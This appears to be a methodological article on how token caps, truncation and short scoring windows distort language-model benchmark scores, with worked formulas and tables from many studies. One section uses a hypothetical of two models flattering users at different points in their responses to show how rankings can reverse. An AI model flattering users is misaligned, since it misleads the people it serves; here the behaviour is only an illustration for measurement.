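The 4,096-token limit affected the reasoning models far more. Qwen3.5-9B reached it before answering in 34.7 percent of its responses, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking in 23.0 percent. Zhang and colleagues closed each unfinished trace with a sentence saying that time was short, then gave the model up to 512 more tokens to answer. They did this 14,623 times across eight models, and only one response was still unfinished afterwards. The resulting scores partly measure how well a model answers when interrupted.

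Some of those traces may have been loops, especially since the open models used greedy decoding. Others may have needed more tokens to finish. On Chen's mathematics problems, Nano's median wrong answer was 9,924 tokens long, and nearly all responses of that length ended on their own. Reaching 4,096 tokens is therefore weak evidence that a trace would never have ended.

Software could instead stop a response when it detects a loop, using a check like Chen's on the last few thousand tokens. Chen did not test this as a stopping rule, and it could cut off responses that would have recovered, since five of Llama's long responses repeated themselves and then ended normally. It would also miss traces in which the model keeps reworking the problem in new words, so a cap would still be needed.

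Any finite cap stops an endless response, whether it is set at 1,000 tokens or 100,000. Runaways therefore justify having a cap, and the case for a short one has to rest on cost. The cost of a higher cap depends on how many responses are still unfinished at the current one. Raising the cap from *b* to *b′* adds, per response, at most

(b′ − b) × (1 − F(b))

tokens on average, where 1 − F(b) is the truncation rate at the current cap. For Super, doubling the cap from 65,536 to 131,072 would add at most 70 tokens per response to an average of about 3,800, an increase of less than 2 percent.

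Raising the cap uses many more tokens when many responses are unfinished. In *GVS5H* (2026), a study of programming tasks, Qwen3.8-27B reached a cap of 128,000 tokens in 150 of 500 runs, and a cap of 250,000 in 124. In those 124 runs, the model wrote about 15 million tokens beyond the lower cap, while the score rose by 3.2 points, or 16 more successful runs. An evaluator might reasonably decide that this gain doesn't justify raising a cap that is already 128,000 tokens, but that is little reason to set a cap of a few hundred tokens for a model that normally writes several thousand.

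## How far can a cap move an accuracy score?

A cap that is too low can remove almost all of an accuracy score. In Verma's GSM8K runs of Qwen3-8B without a reasoning trace, accuracy rose from almost zero to over 90 percent as the cap increased. The prompts, the greedy decoding and the rule for finding the answer stayed the same throughout.

| Cap (tokens) | Accuracy | Truncation rate |
|---|---|---|
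| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

At eight tokens the model got one problem right. Since only the cap differed between runs, the cap explains the whole 93-point difference.

The scores level off at a cap of 1,024 tokens. Only about three responses were still unfinished at that cap, and a higher cap doesn't change finished responses. Raising the cap to 4,096 could therefore move the score by about 0.2 points at most, which fits the tiny change in average length that Verma saw over that range.

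### Why the loss is so abrupt

The scorer for GSM8K gives credit only for the final number, not for the working before it. If a correct answer is complete at token 300, the response scores nothing under a cap of 299 and full marks under a cap of 300.

The score at a given cap is the share of responses that reach a correct answer before the cap. GSM8K problems are similar in length and difficulty, so the answers appear at fairly similar positions in the responses. About 87 points of the 93-point change in accuracy came between caps of 128 and 512 tokens. Scoring each step of the working would show a more gradual loss.

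A response can give its answer before it ends. At 256 tokens, only 40.8 percent of responses had finished, but 51.55 percent counted as correct. At least 10.75 percent of all responses therefore received credit despite being unfinished, probably because the cap fell in the closing words after the answer.

The same cap can have very different effects in different studies, even with the same model and problems. Nie, Liu and colleagues (*The Coupling Tax*, 2026) also ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K without a reasoning trace. The model scored 87.5 percent at 256 tokens, 36 points above Verma's result, and 93.1 percent at 512 tokens, about one point above. Their responses averaged around 150 tokens, compared with around 290 for Verma's, so many more of them fitted into 256 tokens. Different prompts may explain the difference in length.

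### When the reasoning uses up the cap

Nie and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off under equal caps to see how much accuracy a reasoning model loses under a shared cap. They used GSM8K, MATH-500 and 1,187 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The BIG-Bench Hard questions they chose involve no calculation. Some ask who holds which object after a series of swaps.

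| Test | Cap (tokens) | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | 87.5% | 18.0% |
| GSM8K | 512 | 93.1% | 56.9% |
| MATH-500 | 2,048 | 68.4% | 54.8% |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | 68.6% | 71.0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 256 | 49.9% | 16.6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 512 | 66.4% | 45.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1,024 | 75.1% | 73.6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,048 | 75.1% | 86.0% |

On GSM8K, the gap between the two modes closed at a cap of 2,048 tokens, where both scored about 93 percent. Responses averaged 744 tokens with thinking and 153 without it.

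An evaluator who tested BIG-Bench Hard only at 512 tokens would conclude that thinking lowers this model's score by 20 points, but at 2,048 tokens thinking raises it by 11 points. The cap has the largest effect on the object-swapping questions. With thinking on, the model got 0.8 percent of them right at 256 tokens and 99.2 percent at 2,048, while with thinking off it got 88.8 and 94.8 percent.

Small differences in the table are less reliable. When Nie and colleagues ran MATH-500 with thinking off on another type of GPU, the score at 2,048 tokens was 64.4 percent instead of 68.4. That 4-point difference is larger than the 2.4-point lead for thinking at 4,096 tokens. The gaps at low caps are far too large to be the result of hardware.

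### Splitting the score into finished and truncated responses

A short formula shows how truncation produces these scores. As before, *F(b)* is the share of responses that finish within a cap of *b* tokens. Let *a_c* be the accuracy among finished responses and *a_t* the accuracy among truncated ones. Every correct response belongs to exactly one of these groups, so

Acc(b) = Pr(correct and finished) + Pr(correct and truncated)

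and therefore

Acc(b) = F(b) × a_c + (1 − F(b)) × a_t

For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with thinking on and a cap of 512 tokens, Nie and colleagues measured *F* at 0.374, *a_c* at 99.0 percent and *a_t* at 31.8 percent:

0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 37.0% + 19.9% = 56.9%

Nearly all the errors came from truncated responses. The match with the observed score proves nothing by itself, because the formula must hold whenever all three quantities come from the same responses.

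Almost a third of the truncated responses were correct. When a response contained no marked answer, the scoring program took the last number in the text. The model often reaches the right number and then goes on to check it, so this rule can find the answer in an unfinished trace. The value of *a_t* therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as on the model. Different rules may also explain why Verma's run scored 8.4 percent and Nie and colleagues' scored 18.0, although both used the same model at 256 tokens with thinking on.

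Nie and colleagues report that without such rules the score at 512 tokens would fall below 6 percent, which they attribute to truncated traces with no readable answer. Truncation can't be the whole explanation, because the finished responses alone contribute 37 points. A scorer that gives less than 6 percent must also be rejecting most of the finished responses. Only 6.1 percent of all responses contained an explicit final-answer marker.

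The definition of "finished" also matters a little. Nie and colleagues counted a response as finished only if it used less than 95 percent of the cap. Counting every response that stopped before the cap, 41.3 percent finished, so some of the responses they counted as truncated had ended on their own.

The formula makes a real prediction when someone uses *a_c* and *a_t* measured at one cap to estimate the score at another. This worked fairly well on BIG-Bench Hard, where figures from 512 tokens predicted the score to within 0.8 points at 2,048 tokens and 4.3 points at 1,024. On MATH-500, a prediction from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens missed by about 12 points because accuracy among truncated responses rose from 17.8 to 36.5 percent. Longer unfinished traces are more likely to contain the answer already.

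Accuracy among finished responses can also change with the cap, since easy problems tend to produce short traces that fit under a low cap. The 99.0 percent at 512 tokens is therefore not an estimate of what the model would score with no cap.

The same formula gives the point at which thinking starts to pay. If *d* is the accuracy with thinking off, the two modes are equal when

F(b) = (d − a_t) / (a_c − a_t)

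If *d* is 93.1 percent, *a_c* is 99.0 percent and truncated responses are never correct, *F* has to reach about 0.94 for thinking to match non-thinking. Qwen3-8B finished 92.8 percent of its GSM8K traces at 2,048 tokens, the limit at which Nie and colleagues found the two modes level in accuracy. When a model already does well without thinking, almost every trace has to finish before thinking can improve the score.

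### Why larger models scored worse at 512 tokens

Nie and colleagues also tested two larger models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, on GSM8K at 512 tokens.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93.1% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.2% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.5% | 18.4% |

The larger models could solve the problems, as their scores with thinking off show, but they wrote longer traces. The median trace was 993 tokens for the 9B model and 540 for the 8B model, and only 0.7 percent of the 27B model's traces finished within 512 tokens. Even with a 4,096-token cap, the 27B model scored 87.5 percent with thinking on and 98.0 percent with it off.

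Nie and colleagues present this as a penalty that grows with model size, but their comparison cannot separate size from model generation. The 8B model is from the Qwen3 series, and the other two are from the later Qwen3.5 series. The 9B model is only slightly larger than the 8B but scored 41 points lower. The 27B model scored slightly higher than the 9B and is three times its size.

In a smaller test, Qwen3-32B scored 60.0 percent on 120 GSM8K problems at 512 tokens with thinking on. The 8B model of the same generation scored about the same, 56.9 percent, although the 32B model is four times as large. This suggests that model size does not explain the low scores. They are low because the traces are long, and in this case the newer generation wrote longer ones.

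### What a higher cap gives back

Suppose an evaluator reruns the test with a cap high enough for every response to finish. Let *a_f* be the accuracy that the previously truncated responses then reach. The score changes by

(1 − F(b)) × (a_f − a_t)

Raising the cap can increase the score by at most the truncation rate. The actual increase depends on how many of the unfinished problems the model can solve with more tokens.

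Opoku and Banahene (2026) provide a test of this in *CleanScore*, using five ordinary assistant models. They wanted to know whether models do better on a benchmark question's published wording than on new rewordings, which could suggest that the question had appeared in the models' training data. They gave each model 200 GSM8K problems, each in its original wording and two new ones, with a cap of 320 tokens. After finding many truncated responses, they reran the test at 768 tokens.

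| Model | Truncation rate at 320 | Accuracy at 320 | Accuracy at 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.8% | 71.0% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.7% | 47.5% | 69.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25.3% | 72.0% | 86.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11.3% | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 14.5% | 47.5% | 48.5% |

The truncation rates cover all three wordings, but the accuracies only the original. At 768 tokens, 2.0 percent of SmolLM2's responses were still unfinished, compared with almost none of the other models' responses.

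The low cap changed the ranking. Phi-3-mini led Qwen2.5-7B by 11 points at 320 tokens and trailed it by 5.5 at 768. Qwen2.5-1.5B and SmolLM2 had the same score at the lower cap but were 21 points apart at the higher one.

SmolLM2 had a higher truncation rate than Phi-3-mini but gained only one point, probably because it would have gotten most of its unfinished problems wrong anyway. A high truncation rate is a reason to distrust a score, but it doesn't show how much the score would rise with a higher cap.

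Opoku and Banahene changed the answer-reading program along with the cap, so the extra tokens may not explain the whole gain in their rerun. The new program also accepted answers in a LaTeX box, a format the Qwen models tended to use. The choice of extraction rule can greatly affect scores, which ranged from 54.59 to 90.37 percent when Verma applied three different rules to the same set of Qwen3-8B responses.

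There is some reason to think truncation mattered more here than the change of scoring program. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the answer phrase that the first program searched for in only 8.8 percent of its responses, yet it scored 71.0 percent, so that program must already have had another way to find most of the answers. Scoring the old responses with the new program would separate the two effects.

The token limit hardly changed Opoku and Banahene's main comparison, between scores on the original wording and the new ones. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.5 points lower on the original wording at 320 tokens, and 0.8 points lower at 768. For the three models whose truncation rates they compared by wording, the cap affected the original and new versions about equally, so most of the loss cancelled out. A cap can therefore badly distort a score but barely change the difference between two conditions, if it affects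 both equally.

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, lowering the cap while keeping the other decoding settings fixed. They gave Qwen3-4B, with thinking on, four sets of mathematics problems. Its average accuracy fell from 62.4 percent with a cap of 8,192 tokens to 31.9 percent with a cap of 2,048, which truncated 93.3 percent of its responses. Even the higher score may be too low, because responses to the AIME problems averaged 7,683 tokens under the 8,192-token cap, and many of them probably reached it.

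Zeng and colleagues also trained the same model to write shorter traces. One trained version averaged 1,886 tokens per response and scored 61.0 percent under the 8,192-token cap. Traces of about 2,000 tokens were therefore long enough to nearly match the original model's accuracy when the model finished them, but cutting the original model's longer traces at that length halved its score.

A limit can also distort comparisons between models from different companies. To save money, Zeng and colleagues limited Gemini 3.1 Pro to 2,048 thinking tokens, and it scored 54.4 percent, below the 62.7 percent of their trained 8B model. In a later run with an 8,000-token budget, Gemini scored 88.0 percent, and its score on the AIME problems alone rose from 10 to 80 percent. The 8B model therefore led only at the lower budget, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix.

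The paper describes the lower limit as an instruction in the prompt. But another model in the comparison, Kimi K2, averaged exactly 2,048 tokens on the AIME problems and solved none of them, which suggests that a hard cap was also in force. If so, the test cannot show how much of Gemini's drop in accuracy came from being asked to think less and how much from being cut off.

### Separate limits for the trace and the answer

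If a long trace leaves no room for the answer, one remedy is to give the answer its own tokens. Nie and colleagues tried this in three steps. The model first attempts the problem with thinking off, and the software accepts the response if it finishes. Otherwise the model starts again with thinking on and a separate cap for the trace. If the trace reaches that cap, the software passes the unfinished trace to a new run with thinking off and a few hundred tokens for the answer.

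The baseline was the same procedure without the final answering run. On MATH-500, adding that run raised the score from 55.0 to 67.2 percent with a trace cap of 2,048 tokens, and from 71.8 to 74.0 percent with a cap of 4,096. The gain was smaller with the higher cap because more traces finished within it. Of the 284 problems that needed a trace, 25 had a finished trace under the lower cap and 127 under the higher one.

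The answering run helped most where every trace was unfinished. On 106 hard problems with a trace cap of 1,024 tokens, it raised accuracy from 10.4 to 35.8 percent. For Qwen3.5-27B at 4,096 tokens, average accuracy over three runs rose from 45.0 to 79.5 percent. Nie and colleagues had to reconstruct the 45.0 percent figure from server logs.

This shows that the model could give answers that the shared cap prevented. The unfinished traces may not have contained those answers, because the answering run also receives the problem and may solve it from scratch. As with the interrupted traces in CaseScope, the resulting score measures a different procedure from letting the model finish its own reasoning.

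### Can an unfinished trace be worse than none?

In another test on GSM8K, Nie and colleagues let Qwen3-8B write a 256-token trace, then gave it up to 256 more tokens to answer with thinking off. It scored 67.6 percent, compared with 18.0 percent when the trace and answer shared 256 tokens. Surprisingly, it did better still in this experiment with 256 tokens and no trace, scoring 87.0 percent.

The token counts suggest a reason: the unfinished trace may have led the model to give a bare answer instead of working through the problem itself. The two stages together averaged 263 tokens and a trace alone averaged about 255, so the answering stage usually added only a few tokens. Without a trace, the model wrote 147 tokens on average, which is enough to work through the problem.

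In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) compared limited reasoning with no reasoning in four commercial models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. In one condition the model reasoned step by step, and in another it had to answer directly. For each condition, they measured how many tokens each model used without a limit, then capped the model at 10, 30, 50 or 70 percent of that number on AIME problems.

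Under a limit, DeepSeek scored lower with reasoning than without it. At 50 percent of its usual length, it scored 17 percent with reasoning and 53 percent without. At 30 percent, the scores were 7 and 47 percent. At the tightest limit, Gemini scored 17 percent with reasoning and 67 percent without. Grok was the exception, scoring 83 percent with reasoning at one-tenth of its usual length.

All these percentages are consistent with a set of 30 problems, on which 17 percent is five correct answers and 53 percent is sixteen. The gap is large, but a few problems either way would change the exact figures. The two conditions also didn't get the same number of tokens, because half of a long reasoning response is likely to be much longer than half of a direct answer. The DeepSeek result is more striking for this reason, since the condition that probably had more tokens scored lower.

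Su and colleagues suggest that unfinished reasoning misleads the models, which then give answers that contradict it. Their scores don't establish this, because a response that ends before the answer counts as wrong even if its reasoning was good. Truncation alone could therefore produce the same result. Testing their explanation would require giving the model an unfinished trace and asking for an answer, with enough room to work the problem out. Nie and colleagues' GSM8K test comes close, but its answers are very short, so its result could have a different cause.

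It is also unclear why Grok held up so well. The limit may not have restricted all of its reasoning. When Zeng and colleagues asked Grok 4.1 Fast to think for at most 2,048 tokens, it averaged 9,361 tokens on AIME problems.

The form of the reasoning can also matter. Su and colleagues had the models reason only in program code or only in written comments. With reasoning at 30 percent of its usual length, Gemini scored 43 percent with code and 0 percent with comments. They suggest that a partial program still conveys a method. But they got the answers by running the code, so the model could write a calculation without working out the result, which may also explain the difference.

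### Traces that stop early without reaching the cap

An unfinished trace does not always mean the cap was too low. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned reasoning models on chemistry questions whose example answers contained explanations but no separate reasoning traces. They then tested the models on 256 GSM8K problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens for the prompt and response combined.

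Before fine-tuning, Olmo-3-7B completed its trace on 99.6 percent of the problems and solved 96.5 percent. After fine-tuning, 55.1 percent of its traces were incomplete and its accuracy fell to 41.4 percent. But only 0.4 percent of its responses, or one in 256, reached the token limit. In almost all the other incomplete responses, the model produced the end token before closing the trace and giving an answer.

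Twist and colleagues call all these traces truncated, but an evaluator who checked only how many responses reached the cap would find nothing wrong.

The model still did well when it completed its trace, solving 92.2 percent of those problems. Completed traces made up 44.9 percent of the total, and

0.449 × 92.2% = 41.4%

which equals the overall score. Practically none of the incomplete traces led to a credited answer. The loss has the same form as the loss from a low cap, but a higher cap would recover almost none of it.

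Training on examples with complete traces did not solve the problem for Olmo-3-7B. Twist and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write reasoning for about 90 percent of the training questions, each with a proper closing marker. After this training, Olmo still left 78.9 percent of its GSM8K traces incomplete, and none of the responses reached the limit. The method worked well for the other three models in the study, and its failure on Olmo remains unexplained.

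On chemistry questions, the same fine-tuned model often ran out of tokens instead of stopping too early. Without the added reasoning in its training data, it left 41.8 percent of its traces incomplete, and 39.8 percent of its responses reached the limit. A higher cap might have let some of those responses finish. Since the same model can have either problem depending on the test, an evaluator needs both the stop reason and a check that the response contains a complete trace and an answer.

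## Does the beginning of a response represent the rest?

When the answer comes at the end of a response, a low token limit cuts off enough answers to eliminate most of the accuracy score. Other behaviours, such as flattering the user or stating a falsehood, can appear anywhere. An evaluator who checks only the opening for these behaviours assumes that the rest of the response is similar.

### How a short window can reverse a ranking

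Let *h(t)* be the probability that a behaviour first appears at token *t*, given that it has not appeared before. A response that avoids the behaviour for *n* tokens has to avoid it at every one of them, so the probabilities of avoiding it, 1 − h(t), multiply. The share of responses that show the behaviour within *n* tokens is therefore

R(n) = 1 − ∏ (1 − h(t))

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for every token from 1 to *n*.

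In a hypothetical example, the behaviour is flattery, and two models write responses of at least 512 tokens. Model A can flatter the user at any point, with *h* = 0.001 throughout. Model B flatters only at the start, with *h* = 0.005 for the first 20 tokens and zero afterwards.

| Tokens scored | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 512 | 40.1% | 9.5% |

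Flattery appears almost five times as often in B as in A when an evaluator scores only the first 20 tokens, but more than four times as often in A as in B when the evaluator scores 512. Both results are correct for the text scored, and the ranking reverses just after token 100.

The 20-token scores contain no information about *h* after token 20, so no correction to them could reveal this. Assuming that the early rate continues would give the right answer for A, but it would predict flattery in 92 percent of B's responses. Response length also matters. If all of A's responses ended at 50 tokens, its rate would reach only 4.9 percent and B's would still be higher.

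### Events, averages and final answers

If later text cannot undo an event, such as a line in the wrong language, the event is at least as common in full responses as in a short window. The short window therefore gives a minimum rate for each model, but as A and B show, these minimums are not enough to rank two models.

An average or a score for the final answer can rise or fall as the response continues. Suppose a response makes five statements. The first is false, the next three are true, and the last correctly retracts the first. The response contains an error whether it is measured after the first statement or at the end. But after the first statement, none of its statements is true and its position is wrong, while at the end, 80 percent of its statements are true and its final position is right.

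### Reading an answer from the first token

The shortest part of a response that can be measured is a single token. In multiple-choice tests, evaluators often compare the probabilities of the option letters as the first token and count the most probable letter as the model's answer, without having the model write a response.

In *My Answer is C* (2024), Wang, Ma and colleagues compared this method with what models wrote. They gave six assistant models 414 questions from OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice opinion-poll questions, and repeated each question ten times with the options in a different order. A trained classifier identified the option chosen in each written response. The two methods disagreed on 66.2 percent of the answers from the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3 percent of those from the largest. Refusals explained part of the disagreement, but much of it remained when refusals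 were excluded.

They also used MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, where each question has a correct answer.

| Model | Disagreement | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

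For Mistral 7B, the two methods recorded different answers to 15.1 percent of the questions, but their accuracy scores differed by less than a point because most of the differences cancelled out. Two methods can therefore give a model similar overall scores even when they often record different answers to individual questions.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which the first token of a response can mislead. The token may not be an option letter, as in "I believe the answer is A", or it may be a letter that isn't the answer, as in "A possible answer could be C".

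On MMLU, the most probable first token of Llama-3.1-8B was an option letter only 9.5 percent of the time. Cappelletti and colleagues raised that figure to 99.3 percent by starting each response for the model with a phrase ending "my answer is". Accuracy under first-token scoring rose from 63.1 to 68.4 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 33.9 to 72.1 percent for Gemma-2-9B. Much of Gemma's low score therefore came from how it starts a reply rather than from missing knowledge. Even with the phrase, though, Mistral-Nemo-12B's most probable token was an option letter only 61.9 percent of the time.

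Newer models' first tokens can also differ from their eventual answers. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, asked Qwen3 models to forecast, by choosing one of five numbers, how many of 100 readers would answer a multiple-choice question correctly. The prompt quoted the question, including its instruction to reply with a letter. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable first token was an answer letter, because the model began by answering the quoted question. In one example it wrote "A" and put its forecast, 50, on the next line.

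A program that compares only the five numbers at the first token returns a forecast even when the model was about to write something else. Guo and colleagues measured these forecasts by their AUC, the probability that a question the reader got right receives a higher forecast than one the reader got wrong. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The average over three Qwen3 models was 0.49, and 0.62 when the reply already began "Out of 100 such readers, about".

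A score can still work when it is based on tokens the model is unlikely to write. In another test, a program judged whether a model's answers to trivia questions were correct by comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False". The model was not about to write either word, but the comparison still predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.86. The only way to find out whether such a score works is to test it against the outcome it should predict.

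A short answer can also be reliable if the software asks for it in the right way. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, produced 32 million simulated survey answers with ten models and eight methods. They changed the labels and order of the options and measured how often each method still gave the same answer, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, some of the results were:

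| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.27 |
| First-token probabilities after "My answer is" | 0.32 |
| The model fills in a fixed form that accepts only valid options | 0.74 |
| The model answers freely, then classifies its own answer | 0.76 |

The form takes only a few tokens to fill in, but it was almost as consistent as a free answer. It also predicted real people's answers better than first-token scoring did, and the difference was significant in three of the four surveys. Adding "My answer is" improved consistency here much less than it improved accuracy in the tests by Cappelletti and colleagues, so it is not a reliable fix.

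The same doubts apply outside multiple-choice tests. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of testing whether models refer to people by the wrong pronouns. One test compares the probabilities of different pronouns in a prepared sentence, and the other checks the first pronoun the model writes when it continues a text. Across six models, the two tests disagreed on 20.2 percent of items. On one data set, the correlation between them ranged from −0.05 to 0.18, depending on the model and pronoun, so results on one test barely predicted results on the other.

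Checking only the first pronoun also limits scoring to a small part of the response, so a response passes even if it later switches from the right pronoun to a wrong one. When people read 2,400 of the responses, they also noticed behaviour that the rule cannot detect, such as using needless gendered nouns and avoiding pronouns altogether.

### Factual errors in later sentences

Biographies are a convenient test of factual accuracy because most of their statements can be checked. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had three commercial systems write biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into short statements of one fact each and checked them against Wikipedia, which supported 58 percent of ChatGPT's statements. For all three systems, Wikipedia supported statements later in a biography less often than those near the start.

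Min and colleagues suggested two reasons why errors are more common later in a generated biography. Biographies tend to open with facts such as nationality and profession, which appear often in training text, and an early error may lead to further errors. They also warned that testing models only on short answers would miss these later mistakes.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the accuracy of biographies written by GPT-4o. In the first sentence, 97.1 percent of the facts were correct, compared with 92.0 percent in the second and 90.8 percent in all sentences after the first. Scoring only the first sentence would give an error rate of 2.9 percent, about a third of the 9.2 percent in the remaining text.

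To test whether errors spread, researchers changed a fact in the first sentence, such as a date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The later sentences were 91.2 percent accurate with the error and 90.8 percent accurate without it. The amount of preceding text also made little difference. A passage about a person's career was about as accurate after 400 words on their early life as after 100.

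GPT-4o was less accurate when it had to write more about one topic. When it wrote 400 words on early life and 400 on career in separate responses, 86.0 percent of the facts were correct. When it covered both topics in one response, with 200 words for each, 88.3 percent were correct. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model gives its most reliable facts first and becomes less accurate as it runs out of them.

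Accuracy also fell as the whole biography got longer, from 94.5 percent at about 100 words to 90.5 percent at about 500. These figures come from separate requests that each specified a length, so the model could choose its facts to fit. They do not show how accurate the first 100 words of a 500-word biography are.

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš report a steeper fall in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025). They tested 16 small open models on 600 topics, asking for five facts about a topic in a single prompt. The models got the first fact right 51.3 percent of the time and the fifth 30.1 percent. The later questions may have been about more obscure details, which could explain some of the fall.

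Right and wrong answers also came in streaks. After four correct facts, the models got the next one right 57 percent of the time, but after three errors, only 24 percent of the time. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues take this as a sign that errors lead to more errors, which conflicts with Zhao's result. But streaks would also appear if a model was more accurate on some topics than others, which is likely here because half the topics came from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed. Zhao and colleagues introduced the error themselves, so their experiment is better evidence about the cause, although it covers only one model and one kind of text.

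Accuracy does not fall in every model. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, asked models to summarise long documents. They divided each summary into five equal parts and had a program score how well the source supported the facts in each part, from 0 to 1. These are the scores of two models for Wikipedia articles of about 3,000 tokens:

| Part of the summary | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
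|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Second fifth | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Third fifth | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Last fifth | 0.58 | 0.83 |

A scorer who read only the first fifth of the summary would rate Llama slightly higher, but Mistral is clearly better over the whole summary. This is a real but mild example of the pattern in models A and B. For articles of other lengths, Mistral scored higher from the start, though sometimes by only 0.01.

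The decline does not seem to be natural to summaries. In one set of human-written news summaries, the score dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end, while in Llama's summaries of the same articles it kept falling. In another kind of text, *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports no systematic rise in false claims towards the end of responses, some of which contained dozens of claims.

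Later text is therefore often less accurate than the opening, but the difference depends on the model and the task, so an evaluator cannot correct for a short window by subtracting a standard number of points.

### When the final answer is still open

Accuracy by position is an average over many responses, so it doesn't show when the outcome of a single response becomes settled. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) studied this by going through GPT-3.5 responses one token at a time. Wherever another token had at least a 5 percent chance of appearing, they substituted it and had the model finish the response 30 times. They did the same with the original token. They used the final answers to estimate which outcomes were still likely at each point, and a statistical test to look for sudden changes.

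One question required the model to identify an actress from her date of birth. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At token 34 the response named Mia Sara instead, and from then on nearly every continuation gave her as the answer. A scorer who read only the first 33 tokens would have found nothing wrong.

On one physics question, the outcome stayed uncertain until the model wrote its answer. The model gave a wrong answer beginning with the token "9", which had a 54 percent chance of being chosen. The token "8", which would have begun the correct answer, had a 29 percent chance. A scorer could not have predicted which answer was coming by reading more of the working.

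Bigelow and colleagues tested 30 items from each of seven tasks. The share with at least one sudden change was:

| Task | Share with a sudden change |
|---|---|
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | 0% |
| Choosing an ending for a story | 7% |
| GSM8K mathematics problems | 27% |
| Multiple-choice algebra (AQuA) | 30% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| MMLU exam questions | 43% |
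| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |

In the algebra, MMLU and last-letter tasks, many of the changes came close to the end of the response. The percentages are rough because testing each response took about a million tokens, which limited the number of items. They also come from one older model. Still, the method shows that a response can change course late, and that an opening shared by right and wrong answers can't be used to score either.

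### What the first token does to length

The opening of a response can strongly affect one property of it while barely affecting another. Liu, Yan and colleagues studied three open reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, in *Beyond the Opening* (2026). Reasoning traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer on average than those that began with "To" or "First".

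An obvious explanation is that different first words lead to different sentences, which then lead to longer or shorter reasoning. To test it, Liu and colleagues took the first 200 tokens of a trace that began with "Okay" or "Alright". They replaced only the first token, kept the other 199, and let the model continue. These are the results on GSM8K when the new first token was "To":

| Model | Tokens still to come, original | Tokens still to come, edited | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, edited |
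|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 | 419 | 88.6% | 86.3% |
| Qwen-7B | 1,019 | 483 | 94.8% | 93.7% |
| Llama-8B | 1,348 | 683 | 89.0% | 86.6% |

Changing one token cut the remaining reasoning by more than half in two of the models and by nearly half in the third, and lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points. The first token must therefore have its own effect, beyond that of the text that follows it.

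Liu and colleagues traced this effect to a small number of later positions where the model's choice of next token depended heavily on the first token. When they stopped the model from using the first token at those positions, the difference in length between traces beginning with "First" and those beginning with "Okay" shrank by 51 to 96 percent.

The size of the effect depends on the task. On programming problems, switching to a "short" first token reduced the remaining length by only 5 to 13 percent. On the harder problems of MATH-500, switching to a "long" first token lengthened the reasoning and improved accuracy. When "Okay" replaced the original first token, Llama-8B's remaining length rose from 278 to 1,992 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 53.4 to 66.8 percent.

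The first token can help predict which responses will reach a cap. Qwen-1.5B's original GSM8K traces averaged about 1,660 tokens in total and were slightly more accurate than the edited ones, which averaged about 620. A cap of 1,000 tokens would probably cut off far more of the originals and make them score lower than the edited traces.

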